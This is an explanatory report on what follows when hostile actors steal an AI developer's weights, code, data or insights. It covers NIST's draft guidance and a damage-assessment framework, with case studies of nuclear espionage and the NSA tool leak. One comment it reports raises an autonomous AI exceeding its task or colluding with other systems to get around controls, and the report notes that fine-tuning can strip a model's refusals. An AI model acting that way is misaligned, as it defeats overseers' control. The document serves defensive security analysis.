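# What follows if a hostile actor acquires an AI developer's core technology, and how to assess it

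## What can be taken from an AI developer, and how the consequences are assessed

An AI developer's core technology is whatever lets it build or run its most capable systems: the trained models, the code and data behind them, the staff's knowledge of how to train better ones, and any discoveries it has kept secret. A hostile actor is a state, company, criminal group or individual that obtains this technology without permission and would use it against the interests of the developer or the public. Nearly all of the technology is information, so a thief can copy it while the developer keeps the original, and months can pass before anyone notices. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model (one at least as capable as any other of its time), though smaller losses from AI companies have led to court cases and press reports.

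How much the theft of a model matters depends partly on who steals it. A state that would have built an equally capable model within weeks gains far less from a stolen one than a state that was years behind.

### Building and running a frontier model

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, the weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them. Training begins with random weights. The program receives text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved them. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of accelerators (specialised chips such as GPUs), for weeks or months. Further training, on example conversations and on tasks whose answers a computer can check, turns the raw predictor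 into an assistant that follows instructions, writes software and refuses some harmful requests. The model's safeguards are these refusals and the filters and monitoring that the developer places around it.

Using a finished model takes far less computing than making one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, while producing one token of output takes about 2 × N. Training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough to generate about 60 trillion tokens with the finished model. A thief also avoids the failed runs and small experiments that preceded training, which the formula leaves out.

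The file containing a model's weights is small for something so expensive. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 22 hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second.

Most customers never handle this file directly. They send requests over the internet to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and receive text back. The developer can watch the requests and close an account.

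### What each asset gives its holder

Whoever holds the weights and suitable hardware can run the model in private, where the developer cannot monitor its use or close the user's account. The holder can also fine-tune the model by training it on new data, and a modest amount of this training can remove its refusals. The weights do not contain the method for building the next model, so a stolen model becomes outdated unless the thief can improve it. The developer cannot recall stolen weights. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines for developers, warns that once weights are widely available, the options for preventing further sharing and modification are "severely limited". The warning concerns deliberate release, but it applies equally to a stolen copy that has spread.

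Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge used in training, such as how to arrange the network, which mixture of data works, how to keep a run stable across thousands of chips, and which promising ideas failed. They make every later model cheaper or better, provided the holder has its own accelerators, data and capable engineers. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads. An employee can pass on a central idea in one conversation, without a large data transfer that a security team could detect, and the developer cannot take it back.

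Source code implements many of the same insights and saves the holder months of engineering. It is usually written for the developer's own machines and internal tools, so a thief has to adapt it. It can also reveal weaknesses in the developer's systems that enable a second theft.

Much of the raw text in training data comes from the public internet. The scarcer parts are the cleaned and filtered selection, answers that the developer paid experts to write, and practice tasks with automatic grading. If the data includes users' conversations, the theft also harms people who have nothing to do with building models. As with weights, the copying of code or data cannot be undone.

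An actor might instead gain access to a running model through a stolen key, an account under a false name, or an employee's login to a model that the company has not released. The actor then needs no accelerators of its own, and the developer can cancel its access. But the actor keeps whatever it has already produced, such as attack software or a large collection of answers on which to train its own model (a practice called distillation).

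Unpublished discoveries are findings by a developer's staff or models that the company has not announced, such as a flaw in widely used software or a weakness in an encryption method. A discovery may fit entirely in a few pages. The developer cannot retrieve the knowledge once it is stolen, but defenders can sometimes make it worthless by fixing the flaw before the thief uses it, a remedy that has no equivalent for stolen weights.

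The U.S. AI Safety Institute groups most of these losses under "unauthorized access". The term covers obtaining information, such as code or weights, that substantially helps an actor recreate a model or its dangerous capabilities. It also covers getting past security measures to use the model. It excludes "unauthorized use", in which someone with legitimate access abuses it, such as by tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards. A stolen encryption weakness falls outside the definition because it does not help anyone rebuild a model.

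### Who takes it, and by what routes

The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, publish joint advice for young technology companies called *Secure Innovation*. The American edition, from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, covers three kinds of thief. States want to speed up their own technology, gain a military advantage or repress their own people. Competitors want a commercial edge, and criminals want money from firms with weak security. The list should also include lone individuals with a grievance or a cause.

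The kind of actor affects which asset is worth stealing. A state with large data centres can run stolen weights at scale and have its own researchers build on stolen insights. A criminal group may have to rent accelerators, and may find it easier to sell the weights or demand a ransom. A rival company would probably gain more from the code and training methods than from the weights, because it can use them in its own products with less risk of detection.

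The American edition and NZSIS's *Five Principles to Secure Innovation*, a one-page version from New Zealand's security service, list the same seven routes: insiders, cyber intrusion, physical theft, international travel, investment, overseas jurisdictions and the supply chain. The British edition, *Secure Innovation*, from the country's protective-security and cyber-security authorities (NPSA and NCSC), adds cases from other industries.

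Several cases involve insiders. The Chinese wind turbine maker Sinovel recruited an employee of an American supplier, who secretly copied the source code of a turbine control system. The supplier lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs. In another case, an employee of an American agrochemical company allegedly discussed jobs with Chinese officials for two years, resigned, copied company files to a memory card and bought a one-way ticket to China. Law enforcement officers stopped him before he boarded. In December 2020, the Netherlands expelled two alleged Russian intelligence officers who had reportedly built a network of sources in the Dutch technology sector.

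Insiders and hackers often work together. In 2020 criminals offered a Tesla employee money to install malware at one of the company's factories so they could steal data and hold it for ransom. The plan failed because the employee reported it.

A hostile actor can gain access to a company's technology by investing in it, without a break-in. NPSA and NCSC describe a British engineering company that accepted a foreign takeover offer and signed agreements to train the buyer and reveal its technology in return for part of the price. Two years later, the buyer had not completed the purchase. By then, the company had lost its licence to make military equipment for Western powers because of its links with the buyer, and it faced administration, a form of insolvency.

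Many AI developers train and run their models in data centres that belong to other companies. An attacker who compromises the cloud provider may reach the model weights without entering the developer's network.

The guidance uses "overseas jurisdictions" to refer to legal compulsion by foreign governments. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, China's National Intelligence Law lets intelligence agencies compel people and organisations to support their work, and they have no right to refuse. Russia's Federal Security Service can force anyone holding data in Russia to hand it over and forbid them from telling the data's owner. A developer with staff, servers or partners in such a country could lose an asset through an order it never sees.

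The seven routes do not include outright seizure, in which a government or armed group takes over an office or data centre. Physical theft is the closest route. Seizure is worth counting separately for a company whose most valuable file may sit on servers in several countries.

### American guidance on model theft

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote guidelines specifically for AI developers. The voluntary guidelines, numbered NIST AI 800-1, cover misuse of "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could also help with weapons or cyberattacks, for example. The institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts commented between the two drafts.

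The third of the second draft's seven objectives covers theft. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants developers to first estimate the danger by considering who might want the model and how skilled they are, how well the company follows existing cybersecurity standards, and whether an insider might act alone or help an outsider. It suggests hiring testers to attempt a break-in. Developers should then match their protection to that estimate, with measures that include barriers against moving large amounts of data out of the company, defences against attacks that extract a model through its own interface, limits on which staff can access the weights, and controls that require two people to act together. An appendix also lists logging employees' conversations with especially dangerous models.

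One recommendation goes much further than the others. If a model is safe only as long as it stays confidential, the developer should not build it until the risk of theft is "sufficiently mitigated". If that risk rises, the developer should adjust or halt the work until the risk is under control.

The institute does not define "sufficiently". The objective consists of nine recommendations on less than two pages, and in five of them the institute asks developers only to "consider" something. The objective includes no graded levels of protection, like the five security levels from the research organisation RAND, and no steps for the days after a theft.

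Critics of the first draft had already called for more detail. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked for fuller guidance on model theft in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, and RAND asked for more specific advice on threat profiles and risk thresholds in *A Response to NIST AI 800-1*. The second draft was longer, but most of the new material dealt with evaluating models and with biological, chemical and cyber misuse. Risk thresholds came up again in March 2025, as the first of five changes the Center for AI Policy suggested in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). In its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology supported the advice on insiders and proposed extending it to AI models, since an autonomous system with authorised access might one day exceed its task or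 collude with other systems to get around controls.

A comment from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, raised a different objection to the first draft. It argued that the objective on theft assumed that weights are secret, and so made no sense for developers of open-weight models, who publish their weights for anyone to download. The objection is fair, and the second draft's title for the objective ends with "if necessary".

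NIST appears never to have finalised the guidelines. Its list of current drafts, updated on 2 March (NIST, 2026), still included the second draft, but this is weak evidence because the list also keeps drafts that later ones have replaced. NIST's AI news page showed no final version in early December 2026 either. The US AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice, first to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (FedScoop, *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*) and then to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

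NIST has continued to work on related problems. It took comments until September 2026 on a draft about the security of AI data centres, which Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* discusses. According to MeriTalk, NIST also plans to revise its general guide to handling security incidents to cover attacks on AI systems. The revision could supply some of the missing advice on what to do after a theft.

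### Questions for judging a theft

After a theft, governments sometimes carry out a damage assessment, a formal study of what the thief took and gained. The six questions below serve the same purpose for stolen AI technology. They draw on the U.S. AI Safety Institute's method for assessing misuse. The institute designed that method for developers deciding how to release a model, so it needs some changes to apply to theft.

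1. What did the actor take? The answer should cover how complete and how recent the material is. A training script without its data, or half of a weights file, may be close to useless.

2. What else does the actor need to use it? Weights need accelerators, and insights need engineers as well. Harm in the physical world needs more still. The institute points out that such harm usually follows from a chain of tasks, of which a model helps with only some, and that controls on physical materials may matter more than anything the model can do.

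3. What would the actor have had anyway? It may have had open-weight models, paid access to commercial ones, older tools, or a research programme of its own that was about to succeed.

4. What can it do, to whom, and how soon? The institute recommends a separate threat profile for each combination of actor and harmful task, because a criminal group and a state would use the same ability to find software flaws in different ways. The victims may be the developer, the public, a rival state or the actor's own citizens.

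5. Can it pass the asset on? Copying costs almost nothing, and a second holder may be more reckless than the first. A thief that wants to keep its advantage, however, has a reason to keep the asset to itself.

6. What can defenders still do? They can cancel keys, repair flaws, warn likely targets, and make accelerators harder to get. Contracts and lawsuits help less. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center regards confidentiality agreements as a deterrent and a fallback that is unlikely to stop a determined opponent.

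The third question matters most because added harm depends on it. Added harm is the harm an actor does with the stolen asset beyond what it would have done anyway. The idea comes from "marginal risk", which Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) described as the incremental risk of deploying a model or releasing its weights. CITP wanted the U.S. AI Safety Institute to put marginal risk at the centre of decisions about deployment. NIST gave the concept more prominence in the second draft, where the institute tells developers to measure a model's risk against the tools that malicious actors already have.

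Suppose a gang steals a model and uses it to write fraudulent emails. If a free model would have written them equally well, the theft added almost no harm, however large the fraud. This comparison is hard to make because nobody can observe what would have happened without the theft. The result also changes with time, since a theft that adds a great deal of harm in January may add little by December, once equivalent models are free to download.

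A second measure deals with that timing. The head start is the time between the moment a stolen asset becomes usable and the moment the actor would have had an equivalent anyway:

head start = max(0, E − W)

Here W is the date the stolen asset starts working for the actor, and E is the date the actor would otherwise have built, bought or downloaded an equivalent. If E comes before W, the result is zero. For example, if a company gets stolen code running in March and its own engineers would have finished something as good in September, its head start is six months. If the company had needed until October to adapt the code, the theft would have saved it no time.

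The head start begins at W, not on the day of the theft, because an actor may need months to find hardware or understand what it has. E is always an estimate, and it is often better to give a range than a single date. E also depends on what the actor wants to do with the model. A model a year behind the frontier may already be equivalent for writing fraudulent emails but far from equivalent for finding new software flaws. If the actor would never have obtained the asset otherwise, the head start has no end.

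The formula is a simple way to compare the cases that follow, not an official measure. It measures time, not severity. A criminal with one week's head start on a flaw in hospital software could hurt more people than a company with a year's head start on a better chatbot.

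## Nuclear designs stolen for the Soviet Union and Pakistan

Nuclear weapons programmes offer the longest record of what states do with a rival's most valuable secrets. Historians know roughly what the Soviet Union and Pakistan gained from stolen designs. China's acquisition of American warhead information is still disputed. Three groups assessed it in 1999 and reached very different conclusions, largely because they counted different things as a gain.

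### The Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos with the British team. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb that the laboratory would test a month later. It covered the plutonium core, the blocks of conventional explosive that surround the core and squeeze it until it is dense enough for a nuclear chain reaction, and the small device at the centre that starts the reaction. Two others at Los Alamos, the physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, separately gave the Soviets information about the same bomb.

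The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Lavrenti Beria, the secret-police chief who ran the programme, immediately telephoned an observer who had attended American tests and shouted, "Did it look like the American one?" It did, and The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes the first Soviet reactor and bomb as almost exact copies of American ones. Soviet designers were also working on a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own, but the American design was tested first because it had already worked. The Soviet design was tested in 1951.

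The documents could have been a deception, and even genuine ones could contain mistakes. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the scientific work, had his teams repeat measurements and calculations, often without telling them where the questions came from. He also needed specialists in uranium and plutonium metallurgy to judge the intelligence, so more scientists learned about it.

In the 1990s, some former intelligence officers claimed credit for the Soviet bomb, and the scientists responded by publishing the secret record of their own work. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* recounts that the scientists freely admitted the intelligence had steered them away from wrong approaches, but it had also left many questions that they had to answer themselves. Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017) recalls an interview in which one of them, Georgy Flerov, said the intelligence saved one or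 two years at most. Flerov had a reason to keep the figure low, but History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs*, which credits Fuchs with changing the course of history, gives two years as a conservative estimate, so the two figures are not far apart.

The head start was probably one to two years, because W is August 1949 and E falls between the summers of 1950 and 1951. The Soviet designers' own bomb of 1951 fits this estimate, although they had the stolen information while working on it. A year or two could still matter, since some historians think the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950.

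The speed of the Soviet bomb project depended more on uranium than on knowledge. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a reactor has to make it from uranium, and a reactor large enough to supply a bomb needs many tonnes of uranium. Physics Today's *Soviet uranium boosters* (2021) begins the story of the Soviet bomb at a little-known radium mine in Central Asia, long before Fuchs. But at the end of 1944, the country's whole uranium industry still employed only about five hundred people.

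The Soviets got much of the uranium they lacked from Germany, where their search teams found large stocks in 1945. These included at least 300 tons of uranium oxide that, according to the Rider Institute (2024), fuelled the first two Soviet reactors. The Soviets admitted that the captured uranium saved them at least a year, about as much time as Flerov thought all the spies had saved.

The dates also suggest that materials were the bottleneck. The United States started its first reactor on 2 December 1942 and tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, about 31 months later. The Soviet Union started its first reactor on 25 December 1946 and tested a bomb 32 months later, even though it began with a description of a bomb and the Americans had to invent one. The Rider Institute points out that in both countries significant amounts of plutonium became available only weeks before the test. The comparison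 is rough, because the Soviet Union was rebuilding after a devastating war and might have taken much longer without the design.

Soviet scientists and industry did most of the work of building the bomb, though many Americans at the time doubted that they could. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, recalls that people in the United States in the 1950s portrayed Russians as dependent on a few captured Germans. How much those Germans contributed is still controversial. Anyone who accepted the caricature would have placed E much too late, and so credited the spies with saving far more than a year or two.

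### Pakistan's centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering laboratory called FDO in 1972. FDO worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment company. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, while a bomb typically uses uranium with about 90 per cent. A gas centrifuge raises the proportion by spinning a uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so an enrichment plant passes it through a long series of them.

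In 1974, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, Khan gained access to classified designs for centrifuges with an estimated output of 2 to 5 separative work units a year. This unit measures the effort of enrichment. Making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, roughly enough for a simple bomb, takes about 5,000 units. Pakistan would therefore have needed:

5,000 ÷ 5 = 1,000 machines at the higher output, or 5,000 ÷ 2 = 2,500 at the lower,

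all running for a year. Each machine contains a rotor that can tear itself apart if it is slightly out of balance.

Pakistan needed more than drawings to build a thousand centrifuges. Khan also took information about the companies that made Urenco's parts, and Pakistan bought special steel, bearings and electrical equipment from European suppliers. Many of these purchases were legal because export rules at the time covered complete centrifuges more thoroughly than components.

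Khan returned to Pakistan in December 1975 and founded his laboratory at Kahuta the next year, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Museum. Pakistan enriched its first small quantity of uranium in 1978. By most estimates, it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb by the mid-1980s, about ten years after the theft. It tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

Pakistan's other route to a bomb was plutonium, and its first reactor for producing plutonium started only in 1998. Measured against that date, the stolen designs saved Pakistan more than ten years. This estimate is probably too high, because without centrifuges the government would have put more money and people into the reactor. Even half of it would exceed the time the Soviet Union saved. Pakistan had much less industry and fewer nuclear scientists than the Soviet Union, so it would have taken longer to develop equivalent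 designs by itself.

### How the designs spread

A Dutch government inquiry that ran from 1975 to 1980 concluded that Pakistan had obtained the design of a Dutch centrifuge and replicated it, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The inquiry ended seven years before Khan's first known sale to another country.

*The father of Iran's nuclear programme*, by Treverton and Arms, describes how Khan offered Iran centrifuge designs and a starter kit of components for $3 million in 1987. Iran built its first enrichment machines from his design and later received drawings of a more advanced model. The CIA knew about the 1987 sale by 1989, but American analysts thought it was a one-off or had produced no results. The International Atomic Energy Agency later found that Khan remained Iran's main nuclear supplier throughout the 1990s.

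Khan's network became what the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, calls "one-stop shopping". It sold blueprints, components, complete centrifuges, uranium gas to feed them and, by some accounts, a design for a nuclear weapon. It began dealing with Libya in the early 1990s and may have continued into 2002. North Korea received nuclear technology in exchange for ballistic missile technology, according to an expert interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation*. Khan admitted selling enrichment technology to North Korea, which denies having bought it.

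In October 2003 Western governments seized centrifuge parts on a German-owned ship bound for Libya. Libya then gave up its weapons programme, and the revelations that followed broke up Khan's network. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a think tank, compiled a chronology of Khan's activities and warned that their full extent was unknown.

The three customers had different results. Libya bought almost everything it needed for an enrichment plant but never got one working. Iran announced its first enriched uranium from a linked series of centrifuges in 2006, nineteen years after its first purchase, though it had paused the work for part of that time under diplomatic pressure. North Korea used plutonium from its own reactor for its first nuclear test, in 2006, so centrifuges offered it a second way to make bombs. Even a buyer with designs and finished parts needed years of skilled engineering.

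The sale of the stolen designs to other countries nevertheless probably mattered more than Pakistan's own use of them. Pakistan already had a nuclear programme and another possible route to a bomb. Khan's designs helped Iran start an enrichment programme that has occupied diplomats and military planners for decades, and they reached at least two other governments. An assessment in 1980 that considered only Pakistan would have missed the spread to these countries.

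Pakistan's government maintains that Khan acted for personal gain and without its knowledge. Outside experts have questioned whether he could have done so without official help. If the government's account is true, one well-placed person was able to sell nuclear technology that the state had strong reasons to keep.

### Three assessments of China's gains

In 1995 a Chinese man approached the CIA and handed over a secret Chinese document. It contained American information about the W-88, the warhead on Trident submarine missiles, and about several other warheads. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent him, but its analysts still believed the American information was genuine.

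A House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox was investigating China's access to American missile technology when it extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. It published a declassified report in May 1999, and the Arms Control Association's *Cox Report Overview* reproduces the main conclusions. The committee counted both the stolen information and the weapons China might one day build with it as gains. It judged that the stolen secrets had put China's design information "on a par with our own", and that China had moved from 1950s designs to modern ones in a handful of years. It also concluded that without the theft, China would have found it "virtually impossible" to build and test small warheads before it pledged to stop testing in 1996.

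The American intelligence agencies had released their own damage assessment a month earlier, and had found fewer effects on the Chinese programme than the committee did. According to the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, espionage had "probably accelerated" the development of future weapons by helping China avoid less promising approaches. The agencies thought that China was more likely to use the information in its own designs than to copy American warheads. They did not know whether it had obtained any blueprints, and they saw no resulting change in the weapons China had deployed. China had also learned from conferences, contact with foreign scientists, press leaks, declassified documents and its own research, and the agencies could not tell how much each source had contributed.

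They also considered whether China might pass the technology on. They had no evidence either way about the American secrets, but warned that a country with newer designs might become less careful with its older ones. Admiral David Jeremiah and five other experts reviewed the assessment before publication and agreed with it. They added that China's weapons programme still had major gaps, in their own comments reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *Introductory Note From the Damage Assessment Review Panel*.

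In December 1999 Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues at Stanford University published *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique of the Cox committee's work. They faulted the committee for never explaining how much China had learned by itself or from public sources. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons, asked what China had obtained beyond public knowledge, whether it was enough to put new designs into service without nuclear tests, and how such weapons would affect American security.

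By this standard, most of the alleged gains were small. Panofsky considered the stolen information about the neutron bomb, a weapon that kills mainly by radiation, irrelevant because the weapon had little military use. (The committee had also wrongly stated that the United States never deployed one.) The W-88 information might help China make a more compact warhead, but Panofsky thought copying one from partial information "extremely improbable". China had about twenty missiles that could reach the United States, against thousands of American warheads. Missiles that could survive an attack might even make a crisis safer, since China would feel less pressure to fire them first.

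The three groups disagreed partly because they measured different things. The Cox committee counted China's possession and possible future use of a secret as a loss. The intelligence agencies looked for signs that the secret had changed China's programme. Panofsky asked whether any such change would make the United States less secure.

They also treated missing evidence differently. Nobody outside China knew what its scientists would have achieved without espionage, so nobody could calculate E. The committee wrote as if the date were far in the future, the agencies declined to estimate it, and the Stanford scholars placed the burden of proof on anyone who alleged that China had gained from espionage.

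Politics and professional loyalties also played a part. The Los Angeles Times' *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side* reports that two senior officials of the Energy Department, which runs the weapons laboratories, had given the Senate conflicting estimates of the damage, and that the committee relied heavily on the more alarming one. A presidential advisory panel under the former senator Warren Rudman complained that the committee had turned possible damage into "probable disaster" (Los Angeles Times, 1999). The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999) quotes John Spratt, a member of the committee, calling the claim that China's design information equalled America's "a reach". The Stanford group had ties to one of the weapons laboratories under criticism, which its editor had directed and where another contributor worked on Chinese affairs.

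Panofsky's argument also has a gap. He argued that China could hardly field new warheads without testing them, and that it had stopped testing. But the committee alleged that stolen information had already helped with the tests China carried out between 1992 and 1996. Panofsky could answer only that no published evidence linked the tested designs to American secrets, which does not rule out a link.

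Later research has not settled how much China gained from American information. *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (Zhang, 2025) gives a detailed technical history of the Chinese programme. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos until 1997 and promoted cooperation with Chinese laboratories, finds support in Zhang's history for the intelligence agencies' view that China used American information to improve its own designs. He concludes, however, that public knowledge is still insufficient to determine how much China gained. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, considers it likely that one Chinese warhead is an adapted version of the W-88.

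The Cox committee's claims led China to break off cooperation between American and Chinese weapons laboratories on securing nuclear materials. The laboratories had held a joint demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, before China ended the contacts in response to the committee's report. Hecker recounts that China later asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials in the Bush administration would not agree to "beneficial", and the laboratories never resumed direct cooperation.

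### Accelerators in the place of uranium

Some writers on AI policy compare AI chips with uranium. Both are physical goods that few countries can produce, and governments can count them, restrict their export and watch for large concentrations. On this view, a stolen AI model resembles a stolen bomb design because its holder still needs scarce hardware to use it.

The main weakness of the comparison is that model weights are a finished product, which a thief can copy perfectly without a factory and pass on as a file. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description, and turning it into one bomb took four years and a new industry. Khan's customers needed thousands of precisely made parts, which had to travel by ship and which governments could intercept.

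## The leak of the NSA's hacking tools

Stolen bomb designs took years to turn into weapons, but in 2017 attackers used hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA) against hospitals, ports and factories within weeks of the leak. The NSA is the American intelligence service that intercepts communications and breaks into foreign computers. Most of the victims had no connection with the agency or the thieves.

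### From the first leak to NotPetya

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that it said came from the Equation Group, security researchers' name for a team at the NSA. It released samples first and offered the rest to the highest bidder. In January 2017 it published a list of what it had. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

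The most damaging tool, EternalBlue, took advantage of a flaw in the part of Windows that organisations use to share files. With it, an attacker could take control of a vulnerable computer across a network without the user clicking on anything. The NSA had used it for more than five years. Former employees quoted in the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out* recalled that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. Another former official called the intelligence it produced "unreal", according to International Business Times' *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*

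The agency reportedly warned Microsoft once it knew of the theft, but it did not tell the public. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 14 March 2017. The company usually credits whoever reports a security problem, but Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) points out that it credited nobody for this one. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and several other tools for anyone to download.

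WannaCry began to spread on Friday 12 May, 28 days later. It was ransomware, a program that encrypts the victim's files and demands money to unlock them. EternalBlue allowed it to move from computer to computer by itself. That evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the program, which stopped it from locking any more machines. The American government later blamed North Korea.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers hid it in an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used for their taxes, and it spread from there using EternalBlue and a second tool. It also demanded a ransom, but its makers could not restore the files. They wanted to paralyse Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices. The United States and Britain blamed Russia in February 2018. *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* (Meyer, 2018) called this step unusual. American prosecutors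 later charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over NotPetya and other attacks.

### Counting the damage

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official British inquiry, reports that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Fortune (2017) reported at least 150 countries, and SC Magazine reported more than 300,000 computers. Infections were hard to count even within one organisation. Infected machines tried to contact a particular web address, but some security teams investigating the attack did too, and British officials could not always tell the two apart.

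The most detailed figures come from England's National Health Service (NHS), which was not a specific target. WannaCry locked computers at 34 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and at 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts escaped infection but still suffered disruption, often because staff had shut down systems before receiving advice. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments, then used the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments to estimate a total of 19,494, excluding appointments with family doctors. At least 139 patients had an urgent cancer referral cancelled, though no NHS organisation reported harm to patients from the attack.

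The £92 million estimate of the cost to the NHS rests on thinner evidence. In the UK government's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care*, officials assumed that the NHS lost 1 per cent of a week's care, worth £19 million, and that each of 80 trusts needed an IT specialist for five extra days during the attack, which added £0.5 million. The remaining £72 million, more than three-quarters of the total, is for recovery work afterwards. Officials estimated it from each organisation's size and how badly the attack had disrupted it, with only a few anecdotal reports as evidence.

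The usual estimate of losses from NotPetya is $10 billion. In *Rewriting History*, a review of losses from 24 major cyber incidents, Johansmeyer (2026) attributes this figure to the White House and considers it the most credible estimate available. A 2018 article in Wired made it widely known, and no official calculation seems to be public. RAND gives a range of $3 billion to $57 billion, but Johansmeyer treats both ends as outliers.

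Company accounts provide a partial check on the White House figure. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) uses company filings and news reports to identify eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly. Their reported costs add up to about $1.8 billion. The drug maker Merck lost $670 million, FedEx lost $400 million, and the shipping company Maersk lost $300 million and had to reinstall 45,000 PCs in ten days. The paper also estimates, from the fall in customers' profits, that these companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion. The total of $9.1 billion is close to the White House figure, but this may be a coincidence, since the study leaves out Ukrainian companies, hospitals and unlisted firms.

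Ukraine, the intended target, suffered only a small part of the damage. Its finance minister suggested a loss of up to 0.5 per cent of national income, or $560 million. Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, notes that the minister called this his "boldest" assumption. Johansmeyer thinks the real loss could have been as low as $200 million. Most of the harm reached other countries through multinational companies with Ukrainian offices. The malware even infected companies in Russia, about 20 by the Irregular Warfare Initiative's rough estimate. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), a hospital group in Pennsylvania lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery computer systems for about a week.

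The leak harmed the NSA too. Once people installed Microsoft's update, the agency lost access to computers it had been spying on for years. The Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core* recounts how the Shadow Brokers also publicly identified Jake Williams, a security expert who had criticised them on his company's blog, as a former member of the agency's hacking unit, a job he had kept quiet.

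### Losing a tool by using it

In 2019 the security company Symantec discovered that another group had been using some of the NSA's tools a year before the leak. Symantec calls the group Buckeye, and CERT-EU (2019), the cyber-security team for the European Union's institutions, describes it as Chinese. On 31 March 2016 Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with a version of an NSA back door, a program that gives an intruder continuing access to a computer. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Buckeye installed the back door with its own tool, which relied on two Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Two of the leaked NSA tools relied on one of those flaws.

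Buckeye may have obtained the NSA's tools without breaking into the agency. Symantec's *Buckeye* suggests that the group recorded network traffic during an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from the recording. A badly protected NSA server or a disloyal insider could also have supplied them, but the technical evidence fits those explanations less well. Buckeye's version of the back door differed from the one the Shadow Brokers published. The group also never used the NSA's program for controlling the tools, so it probably had only a few of them. Researchers had long discussed this kind of recovery in theory, but Symantec said it had never seen a case before, according to Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*.

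If Symantec's explanation is right, better security inside the NSA would not have prevented the loss, because each attack sends the tool, or traces of it, across a network that the target may be watching. A former NSA employee had feared that a target would notice EternalBlue and use it against the United States, where the whole Department of Defense would have been vulnerable.

Buckeye's head start was about a year. W is 31 March 2016, the date of the first known use, and E is no later than 14 April 2017, when the Shadow Brokers published similar tools. Symantec found only three targets from that period. The motive was probably to steal information, and spies who want to keep their access have good reason to use a tool quietly. WannaCry's makers had no head start over anyone else who downloaded the leaked files, but they did far more harm.

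Buckeye seemed to stop operating in mid-2017, but someone kept using its tools until at least September 2018. The group may have passed them on. Microsoft did not fix the second flaw until March 2019, after Symantec reported it.

### Two months to install an update

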